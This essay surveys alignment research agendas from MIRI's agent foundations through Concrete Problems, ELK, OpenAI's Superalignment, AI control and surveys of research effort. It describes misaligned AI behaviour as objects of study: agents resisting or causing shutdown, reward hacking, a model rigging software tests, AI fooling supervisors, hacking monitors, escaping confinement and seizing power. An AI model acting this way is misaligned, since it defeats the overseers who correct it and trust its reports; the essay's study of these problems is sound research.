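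Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model of what theory could do. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can complete this search, but the description shows what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

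"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" selects topics that allow immediate progress, have few people working on them, would help with aligned systems in particular, and would be unsafe to leave to AI systems later. It omits program verification, which it considers crucial, because a large community was already studying it. Requiring immediate progress favors solvable puzzles, as Kuhn would have expected. Avoiding crowded topics guards against the mistake made by Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists, who crowded onto the same projects because they could not see how many others had chosen them.

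One topic is the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off. It has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its designers offer 20 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving the agent, on shutdown, exactly the points it would otherwise have expected, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown. But such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and Fallenstein considered the proposal a partial solution.

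Researchers made more progress on logical uncertainty, the question of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that one has not had time to prove. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treated degrees of confidence as market prices and described an algorithm whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. The algorithm is far too slow to use. A trained mathematician can check the proof, but it does not show whether aligning an AI requires this theory.

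That year Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried to evaluate the agenda. It asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review recent results, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. Reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Discussions with the advisers suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

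MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If so, their reaction was weak evidence either way. All four advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote a rival agenda that appeared the same year. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy stressed its own uncertainty, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years.

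The agenda never attracted many people. In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to research that involved more engineering, but Soares wrote in 2020 that this research had "largely failed". MIRI then scaled back its alignment research and began turning to public outreach and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). The agent foundations team left in June 2024. A commenter speaking for MIRI explained, in a discussion of the newsletter announcing the departure (MIRI, 2024), that its leaders did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the commenter still thought it was good that the work existed. A month later Abram Demski, a member of the team, sought funding in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

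Soares and Fallenstein had hoped the theory would help whether smarter-than-human AI took ten years or a hundred, but MIRI's leaders came to doubt that it would be ready in time. One employee, commenting on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), still considers the team a "slam dunk" for its time, because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. This influence is different from solving the problems on the list.

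### Concrete problems for machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the rival agenda in June 2016. It argued that discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that people could study accidents without them. It proposed five problems, chosen so that machine learning researchers could start experiments at once. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) described the five as minor issues at the time that would matter more for future systems.

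An imaginary cleaning robot illustrates five problems. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (a side effect), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because asking about every object would take too long (a failure of scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (unsafe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

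Amodei and colleagues also explained why some obvious solutions fail. Penalizing every change to the room would make the robot resist changes made by other people. It is better to penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. One could instead limit the robot's influence, but a standard measure from information theory would count a button that cuts power to a million houses as one bit of influence. They acknowledged that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

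Researchers soon built tests for these problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* reported that some were already part of Gym, its collection of practice environments. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid worlds in which the agent sees its reward but not a second score, which records whether it did what the designers wanted. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. Two standard learning algorithms learned to earn high rewards but failed where the reward and the hidden score differed. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference.

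*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reported progress in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die. The method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a second, randomly generated goal. Destroying something usually changes what the agent can do afterward, so the penalty discourages many kinds of damage that nobody has listed.

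Some of the five problems proved more relevant to later AI than others. Companies built chatbots and coding agents before general-purpose cleaning robots, and penalties for side effects have had little visible role in training those chatbots and agents. Reward hacking did appear in later systems. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI caught a model rigging software tests instead of writing code that would pass them. Work on scalable oversight had the largest practical effect. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others trained simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and companies later used a version of this method to make chatbots follow instructions.

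The list may have helped alignment research grow, but other causes were probably more important. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications have increased since 2016 and attributes the increase partly to the spread of deep learning. At the conferences it covers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The share of safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous.

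Researchers could also revise the list easily. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had helped write the original, published a new one with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini in 2021. In a later version for readers worried about human extinction, Hendrycks and a coauthor rated each problem for importance, neglect and tractability, and listed criticisms of working on it. They included building AI systems that do original moral philosophy, a problem on which they knew of no work. But they still limited the list to problems that researchers could study by experiment, preferably without making AI more capable in general.

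### What an AI is trying to do

In 2018, Christiano narrowed the goal of alignment by defining an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. If an AI assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges, the assistant is aligned by this definition but mistaken. Teaching it about the user's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

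Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety agenda, liked this separation of motivation from competence because it isolates the most urgent difficulty. An AI that tries to help can still make serious mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai objected that the definition excludes some urgent problems from "alignment" and makes them seem less important. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment could not keep up, or persuade them with bad philosophical arguments. Christiano replied that a definition should not decide which research has priority, and took back part of his original justification.

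The definition is a framing, not an organizing problem. Christiano called it extremely imprecise, and it is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network. An AI's aims may differ from the objective its developers used in training. Evolution selected people for reproducing, for example, but that is not what most people are trying to do. The definition therefore provides no test, though it can help researchers find narrower questions that might have one.

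### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and that December it published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it considered central to alignment. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI's internal calculations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted picture looks fine. ELK is the problem of training the AI to report such information.

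The obvious method is to have people answer questions about many cases they understand, and to train the AI to give the same answers. But the AI could learn to report either whether the diamond is there or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both rules fit the training equally well, because they give different answers only when the person is fooled, and in those cases people cannot supply the correct answer. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that learns to say what its questioner is most likely to believe, and that answers yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

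ARC used a game of proposals and counterexamples. One person proposes a training strategy, and another describes a situation in which it would produce an AI that reports what people believe instead of the truth. After a single plausible counterexample, the first person must try again. This lets researchers reject ideas in an afternoon without building a powerful AI. A strategy that survived every counterexample would also not depend on guesses about how future AI will work. ARC acknowledged that the situations in its counterexamples might never arise in practice.

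Christiano had already helped run a contest with a much less specific goal. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement* that the first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew over 40 entries in late 2017. This was more than they had hoped for, and they raised the total award from $5,000 to $15,000. The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries. Observers attributed the decline to a lack of prestige and the demands on the organizers' time. One former entrant had been discouraged by how polished the winning entries were.

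The ELK contest had a single question and much more money. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled the counterexamples ARC had already described. According to ARC, the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but nobody received the top prize of $50,000. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC promised to publish the proposals along with counterexamples to them, so an entry could win without solving ELK.

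ARC also hoped the contest would teach people how it thinks about research. One person who spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals found none of the results exciting as a contribution to alignment, but learned ELK well enough to criticize the details. The contest may have done more to train researchers than to solve the problem.

ARC then moved to the more basic question of how to estimate things one cannot prove. For example, about one number in 23 near ten billion is prime. If n and n + 2 being prime were independent events, both would be prime for about one in 529 values of n. That first guess needs correcting because if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too. ARC wanted a general account of such estimates, which it hoped would help people explain an AI's behavior. This question is far removed from the diamond problem, but pursuing it follows Hilbert's advice to look for easier unsolved problems when stuck.

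ELK attracted plenty of proposals in a few weeks, but few other researchers seem to have adopted ARC's standard of looking for the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no worst-case evaluation in its samples of papers on learning from human feedback or on the internal workings of models.

### A four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Success would include convincing experts in machine learning and safety that the team had solved the problem.

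The plan was to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to do much of the remaining work. Leike argued that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, so they could supervise such a researcher even if it worked much faster than they did. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had concluded nearly the opposite, that nobody could safely delegate a problem to a highly intelligent system that had incentives to deceive its programmers. Part of the disagreement is about whether an AI can be capable enough to do the research yet weak enough to supervise.

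The team published an experiment in which weaker models supervised stronger ones, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research. In May 2024, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI dissolved it when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. Later that year, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reported that the company was also breaking up its AGI readiness team and moving its work to other teams.

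OpenAI continued to do alignment research, and Leike took up similar work at Anthropic. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The four-year deadline might have forced the company to report whether it had succeeded, but OpenAI had promised the resources to itself. Unlike the sponsor of a public prize, it could abandon the arrangement without denying anyone a reward.

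### What solving alignment would mean

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that people were using the phrase "solving the alignment problem" without a clear standard. He defined solving it as avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, building superintelligent AI agents, gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and obtaining a significant part of those benefits from the agents. He would count gaining the benefits without building such agents as avoiding the problem instead of solving it.

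Carlsmith deliberately did not require that the agents share human values. He thought keeping them in check and getting useful work from them would be enough. In his view, earlier discussions had often assumed a much higher standard, an AI that people would happily give unlimited power. He also rejected a much lower standard, getting a single dangerous AI to complete a narrow task with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone.

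Under this definition, whether an AI is safe depends partly on its surroundings. An agent that would seize power if doing so were easy might cooperate if other systems were likely to stop it. Improving computer security could therefore help solve alignment without changing the agent. This definition is much closer to what most people want than any score is, but it is hard to use as a test. A takeover would prove failure, but a year without one might mean only that no agent had yet had a good opportunity.

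### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

More recent agendas mostly contain many lines of work instead of one central problem. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assumed that AI would continue to develop along roughly current lines without very large sudden jumps, and they favored measures that developers could adopt quickly. Their first defense against misalignment was to train models to be aligned, partly by using AI to help people judge a model's answers. Their second was to monitor and restrict a model as one would an employee who might be a spy.

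The second approach comes from the field of AI control. As Arb Research describes it, control researchers assume that a model is trying to defeat safety measures and ask whether people can still get useful work from it. They can test this with current models by having one team attempt sabotage while another tries to catch it. The researchers do not need to determine what the model wants, but they must assume that the attacking team's sabotage is about as clever as the model's would be. That assumption gets harder to defend as models become more capable than their testers.

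Anthropic's list of recommended research directions, from January 2025, includes measuring whether models are aligned, understanding their internal reasoning, monitoring them, and supervising them on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Sam Bowman, who led alignment evaluations there, also proposed building many independent checks for misalignment, so that developers could retrain a model when a check raised an alarm. The reasoning is that early systems need not be perfectly aligned if people can catch and correct their faults. But Goodhart's law could apply here too, because retraining until the alarms stop may produce a model that is still misaligned but avoids setting them off.

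Arb Research's review lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic by late 2025, including free tools for auditing models and tracing their internal calculations. Google DeepMind gave lower priority to one of its main interpretability methods after disappointing tests. With several lines of work, a company could drop one without abandoning its agenda, which was harder for MIRI or the Superalignment team.

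The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead tries to recruit specialists in fields such as economics, learning theory and computational complexity by describing alignment problems in terms familiar to them. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers, and by February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects. If paying these specialists to change fields would cost as much as it did for the scientists Myers studied, restating the problems in their terms could be cheaper.

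For complexity theorists, one such problem is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The dishonest side might make an argument so complicated that neither side can find its flaw. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving proposed rules for debate and proved that an honest debater can win under them without vastly more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument is not too sensitive to small changes in probability. Mathematicians can already check the proof, but it doesn't show whether training a real model on debates will make it honest, or whether human judges will behave as the theory assumes.

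Governments have also begun drawing up shared lists of research priorities. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting in May 2026, a year after a similar meeting in the same city. It is meant to attract public and private money so that safety research keeps up with AI's abilities. It is too recent to tell whether it has redirected much research.

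### Checking today or aiming at the future

The agendas differ on the four properties that distinguish organizing problems. Concrete Problems attracted the most experiments because other people could turn its problems into scored tasks. Carlsmith's definition is the closest to the goal, but nobody can turn it into an experiment.

| Agenda | How definite is success? | How can people check it? | How far is it from the goal? | Can people revise it? |
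|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Exact for some theorems, but not for the whole agenda | Proofs | Far, because it studies idealized agents | Yes, by replacing topics |
| Concrete Problems | Exact once someone builds a task | Experiments on present systems | Varies by problem | Yes, and later lists did so |
| Christiano's definition | Vague | No agreed test | Close, but leaves out competence | Yes, though this can cause confusion |
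| ELK | A strategy with no counterexample | People can refute a strategy more easily than confirm one | Close if hidden knowledge is the main difficulty | The question stays fixed, but the subproblems change |
| Superalignment | Experts agree that it is solved | Experiments on present models, then expert judgment | Close if an AI researcher can do the remaining work | OpenAI ended the program early |
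| Carlsmith's definition | An outcome in the world | Mostly afterward | Almost none | Yes |
| AI control | Sabotage fails or people catch it | Staged attacks using present models | Close for early systems, less clear for much smarter ones | Yes, by adding new attacks |

Agendas that can be tested by experiment today study present models, small simulated agents or staged attacks. Researchers who pursue them can learn from failure within weeks, as Amodei and colleagues intended, but must assume that the lessons will hold for more capable systems. Researchers who start from those future systems avoid relying on today's models, but have no such systems to test. In the earlier calculation of when a proxy is worth using, experiments on present models have a high *k*, the number of steps researchers can take for the same effort, but *a*, the real progress per step, is disputed.

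Theoretical work has the same difficulty. MIRI's researchers could prove theorems about ideal agents, and ARC's could find counterexamples without waiting for new technology. These checks were quick and sometimes exact. But a proof about an ideal agent doesn't show that real AI resembles one, and a worst-case counterexample may never occur in practice. MIRI now argues that most of the field works on topics that miss the core difficulties, and Soares and John Wentworth have each developed their own version of this criticism.

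Without a shared test, it is also hard to say how much work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. MIRI still considers the situation dire. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, takes a middle position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

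## Surveys of where alignment effort goes and the dispute over avoiding hard problems

Some researchers accuse the alignment field of drifting toward problems where progress is easy. Testing this requires a record of what people in the field work on. The most detailed public attempt at such a record is a 2025 review by Arb Research, which sorted a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and guessed which of 13 core difficulties each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

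### What the 2025 review counted

The list of difficulties came from Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives the number of agendas for each difficulty.

| Difficulty | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent AI could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
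| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent AI could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power and protect itself | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI pursuing a goal has reason to resist correction | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligent AI as equals | 3 |
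| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe AI first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| Plans that would work may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count toward several difficulties, so the table contains 128 matches for about 70 agendas. The three difficulties with the most matches account for 79 of the 128, or 62%. Each match records what an agenda might achieve, so an agenda that has produced nothing counts as much as one that has worked.

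Some of the numbers are low because of what the team left out. It excluded policy work, such as limiting and monitoring computing power worldwide, which is Dalrymple's own answer to the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe AI first. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) said that their own work on collective intelligence addressed this danger and the fairness problem, but was not really technical AI safety.

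Similarly, the zero doesn't show that nobody has worked on the problem of plans too complex to check. Dalrymple proposes that people check only a formal description of the world and of what a plan must achieve or avoid, while software verifies a proof that the plan meets those requirements. Research on debate between AI systems could arguably count toward this problem as well as toward fooling supervisors.

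Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. A researcher who spent 2025 looking for a way to make AI accept correction, and found none, would probably not appear in the review. The counts may therefore exaggerate the field's preference for tractable problems.

The numbers also depend on how agendas are divided. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the team split and merged many agendas as it worked. Splitting one agenda on misdirected goals into three would raise the top count from 29 to 31, even if no one changed their research. Agendas also differ in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' outputs during training, compared with 10 to 50 on making models forget dangerous knowledge.

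Another researcher might have written a different list. Dalrymple wrote this one to explain how a single research program, now called Safeguarded AI, would deal with each difficulty. The review calls the problems "noncanonical" and attributes them to one view of the field.

### What researchers say they would work on

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom responded to a forum post. Respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current research covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and least enthusiastic about theory.

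Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. But they did not ask respondents why, and their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches. Respondents may have thought that these two areas would help most, even if the field as a whole was likely to fail.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research separately for importance and tractability. Fifty-three did so, mostly for the few areas they knew. An area counted as important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned evaluating AI for dangerous abilities.

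The ranking multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability, both on a scale from 1 to 5. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2.5 for tractability gets 12.5, while one that scores 4 on both gets 16. This rule is sensible for someone with $10 million to spend by 2027, but it disadvantages problems that need ten years of work. Coverage was also thin, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from three people.

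Eight areas rated as highly important did not seem tractable on that budget. One was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem behind ARC's contest. O'Brien and colleagues recommend longer and larger programs for such areas. The survey shows that experts think a modest grant would not make progress on some important problems, but it doesn't show that they avoid those problems.

### Who counts as working on alignment

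In *PSA*, a short forum post published in June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) warned newcomers that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably one new organization, and some people at universities or working independently. They classed most other safety work, such as evaluations, control and policy, as indirect. They did not say this division of effort was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

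One reply under the post estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study how to supervise AI on hard tasks, how honesty generalizes, and what goes on inside models. Both estimates could be right, since they differ mainly in whether they count work on present models. Another reply distinguished methods that would work at any level of ability from methods that only need to work on the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. Anyone who thinks the second kind would be enough will count far more people.

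The post prompted another attempt to map the field that summer, which matched agendas to about a dozen open problems and classified the kind of evidence each agenda had produced. Several cells were nearly empty. Little work seemed to address, for example, whether an AI can trust a successor that it cannot fully verify. The map's creator acknowledged that an empty cell might mean neglect, a problem that no longer mattered, or a mistake in the coding. Within weeks, readers' criticisms led to a revision that removed one supposed alternative route to alignment from the diagram. Only the row for the creator's own research seemed to cover nearly everything, partly because they knew that research best.

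### Soares on the problem most plans miss

The best known complaint about the field's priorities came in 2022, when Soares went through about a dozen alignment plans and asked what each would do about a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Soares compares this to human history. People acquired most of their present abilities through culture instead of genes, then used them to invent birth control, even though evolution had selected them for reproducing.

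As a test, Soares imagines trying to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is easier than building a helpful AI, because diamond has a simple physical definition and the AI doesn't have to accept correction. Yet Soares thinks nobody knows how to keep even this AI aimed at its goal once its abilities grow rapidly. A plan to train AI to be truthful faces the same difficulty, and "truth" is much harder to define than diamond.

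He raises a related objection to ELK. Suppose scientists had scanned the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learned to decode what the animals saw. Their tools would not have helped much once humans appeared and began to think about abstract mathematics. A tool that reads an AI's knowledge might also fail just when the AI becomes dangerous.

Soares called the difficulty "normally hard", not exceptionally hard, but complained that very little effort was going toward it. He thought the likely outcome was "death by problem not assailed". He would have been more hopeful if a hundred largely unrelated agendas were aimed at it, even if he doubted each one. That is reasonable if the agendas are independent. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five agendas and about 87% with a hundred.

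He also warned that he was arguing with imaginary versions of other researchers and had not checked most of his summaries with them. Some researchers he criticized replied that he had misunderstood their aims. ELK, for instance, was meant to help people judge an AI's actions during training, not to survive a sharp left turn. Others thought such a turn unlikely and had chosen to prepare for the futures they expected.

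Stuart Armstrong makes the case for tractable work in an exchange that Soares quotes. Armstrong's company was building image classifiers that flag when their training has left a label ambiguous. For example, a classifier trained to recognize collapsed lungs may really be detecting the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Soares considered this work worth doing but largely unrelated to aiming a superintelligent system. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe elevator and building a safe bridge.

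Armstrong answered that, after many years, philosophy and mathematics had taken this question as far as they could for now. He thought experiments were now necessary and had already improved the theory. If he was right, researchers could use the classifiers to find out which ideas fail. But they might instead learn a great deal about classifiers without learning what would make a solution to the harder problem fail, and the exchange produced no agreed way to tell which was happening.

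### Wentworth on why easy problems win

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, assumed that most of the field was working on what was easy rather than what was needed, and tried to explain why. In his main example, two new researchers get short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, gets some modest results and keeps his funding. Both have behaved reasonably, but the field has gained a researcher on debate and has not gained one on ELK.

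The effect can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 70% of those on the easy one have results to show, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 1 person remains on the hard problem and 49 on the easy one, although nobody preferred easy work. As Wentworth acknowledges, the same thing would happen if the easy problem were the right one to work on. The model can therefore explain the drift without showing that it is harmful.

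Wentworth adds two other causes. The first is that the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety expert thinks this could be acceptable. The second is that individual researchers avoid hard problems. A newcomer may briefly see that tampered sensors could make a failure undetectable, find no way to begin on that problem, and turn to a version that assumes the sensors work. Wentworth blames recruitment from university clubs for much of this. He thinks the field needs people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, in a community mostly separate from the present one.

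Later reviewers of the post were divided. One said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in a major training program, and that much of what he called streetlighting was correctly choosing tractable problems. Another praised his account of flinching but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

In the invented example, better recruits would help only partly. If they had a 40% chance of a result each year on the hard problem, 16 would remain after two years, far fewer than the 49. Funding everyone for two years regardless of results would keep all 100, including those with no useful ideas. The better remedy depends on whether people leave because they lack ability or because funders stop paying.

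Wentworth's critics also defend working on simplified problems. One argues that solving an easier version first has often worked well in complicated engineering, as long as someone eventually solves the hard version. The same critic argues that many descriptions of the "hard part" of alignment do not give researchers a question they can work on. For example, "We do not know what happens inside these models" describes a gap in knowledge that someone must turn into a narrower question before anyone can answer it. The counterargument is that finding the right narrow question may be the hard part, in which case people who work only on questions that are already precise will never reach it.

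Researchers can sometimes calculate whether to begin with the easy part of a problem. Suppose an agenda succeeds only if they solve both A, which takes three years and is sure to work, and C, which takes one year and has a 20% chance of success. Starting with C takes 1.6 years on average, because A is worth doing only if C succeeds. That is an average of 8 years of work per success. Starting with A always takes 4 years, or an average of 20 years per success. But if solving A raises the chance of solving C above 50%, starting with A is better. Researchers avoiding C and researchers preparing for it may both spend three years on A, so an observer can't tell them apart by their papers.

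Another reply is that Wentworth and Soares may be too sure which part is hard. Theorists have published quite different lists of the core difficulties, so most of the lists must be at least partly wrong. A researcher who refuses to leave what seems to be the hard problem may therefore spend a decade on an irrelevant one. Theorists also sometimes choose problems because they are tractable. MIRI selected topics for its 2014 agenda that allowed immediate progress, and its leaders later lost hope in much of that work. This weakens the idea that theorists are the ones facing the hard problems, but it doesn't show that experimenters have chosen better.

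### What counting can settle

Soares said that most of the field, weighted by hours of work, was not trying to solve the problem he feared. Testing this would take a survey of how people spend their time, because Arb Research's numbers count agendas instead of hours. To test Wentworth's explanation, a training program could record each newcomer's first topic, then track who has results, who gets another grant and who changes topic. If people working on hard problems lost funding no more often than others, that would be evidence against his model of selection.

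Counting agendas does not show whether they address the hard part of alignment. In the 2025 review, 29 agendas, more than for any other item, address the danger that goals learned in training will not carry over to new situations, which sounds very much like Soares's central problem. He could reply that researchers learn little about a system whose abilities have suddenly outgrown its training by studying how today's models misbehave on unfamiliar inputs. A critic of Soares who expects gradual change would consider the same 29 agendas good evidence that the field is working on the problem.

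The two sides therefore need to settle how AI is likely to develop. If its abilities grow mainly through training, and each generation resembles the last, researchers can find faults in early systems and correct their methods. If the important change is sudden, success on earlier systems may be misleading. Waiting may not resolve the question, because Soares denies that his view predicts much further warning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle it either. They show that AI has become far more capable, but Soares tied the sudden change to general intelligence and gave no test score at which to expect it.

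Commenters on Nguyen and Barnett's post debated whether anyone has understood a dangerous technology before building it. One argued that new sciences nearly always begin with trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and others offered general relativity as a counterexample. Nuclear reactors may be the closest comparison. Before any reactor sustained a chain reaction, physicists knew that the reaction would grow exponentially if each fission caused more than one other on average, and they had invented control rods. But they could not calculate the necessary quantities from first principles, so they measured them in smaller, safe experiments. Alignment researchers have no equation for predicting where the danger begins, and they disagree about whether present models can serve as those smaller experiments.

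### Paying people to choose among problems

In 2026 some researchers argued that almost nobody is paid to study full time which alignment problems matter. One rough guess put such work at about 0.1% of spending on alignment. Researchers mostly do it in their spare time or while applying for grants, when they have an incentive to make their own plans look good. Funders and AI companies do some internally but publish little of it. One exception is the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of how AI may develop help identify which research would be useful.

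Little effort goes into these judgments. Arb Research spent two hours on each of the 70 agendas in its survey, or about 140 hours in total, apart from collecting and sorting the papers. One Open Philanthropy employee spent more than two-thirds as many hours evaluating MIRI's agenda alone. In September 2026, CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reported on a panel of 14 researchers' responses to 14 statements. It described this as an initial probe and called for more accurate tracking of where researchers disagree.

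There are good objections to spending much more on strategy. Someone stuck on a hard problem may write about strategy because it is more pleasant, which is another way of avoiding the problem. People who have never worked on a problem may judge it badly, and a panel of experts could choose sides by the same intuitions that divide researchers now. Often the only way to learn whether an approach works is to try it. Supporters of more planning answer that the Apollo program and the Normandy landings had full-time planners, and that some planning is compatible with plenty of experiments. But those planners could say what success would look like, which alignment researchers partly dispute.

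Funders could start with an inexpensive step, paying researchers to write up failed attempts. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends months learning why ELK is hard, then leaves without publishing anything. Paying her for another month to explain what she tried and where it failed would give the next person a better start and record some of the work that surveys miss.

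## Experiments on whether alignment metrics track the intended goal

Since 2024, several groups have examined whether better scores on alignment tests come from better-aligned models, which surveys of agendas can't show. They have looked for other possible causes of higher scores and tried winning methods on tests and models that weren't used to develop those methods.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

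Larger models usually do better on almost any test. If a larger model also does better on a safety benchmark, its developer can claim progress on safety without having done any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many benchmarks allow such claims.

They first needed a single number for a model's general ability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores of 26 chat models in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If w_j is the weight of benchmark j, the score of model i is

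capabilities score of model i = Σ_j B_ij w_j

This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

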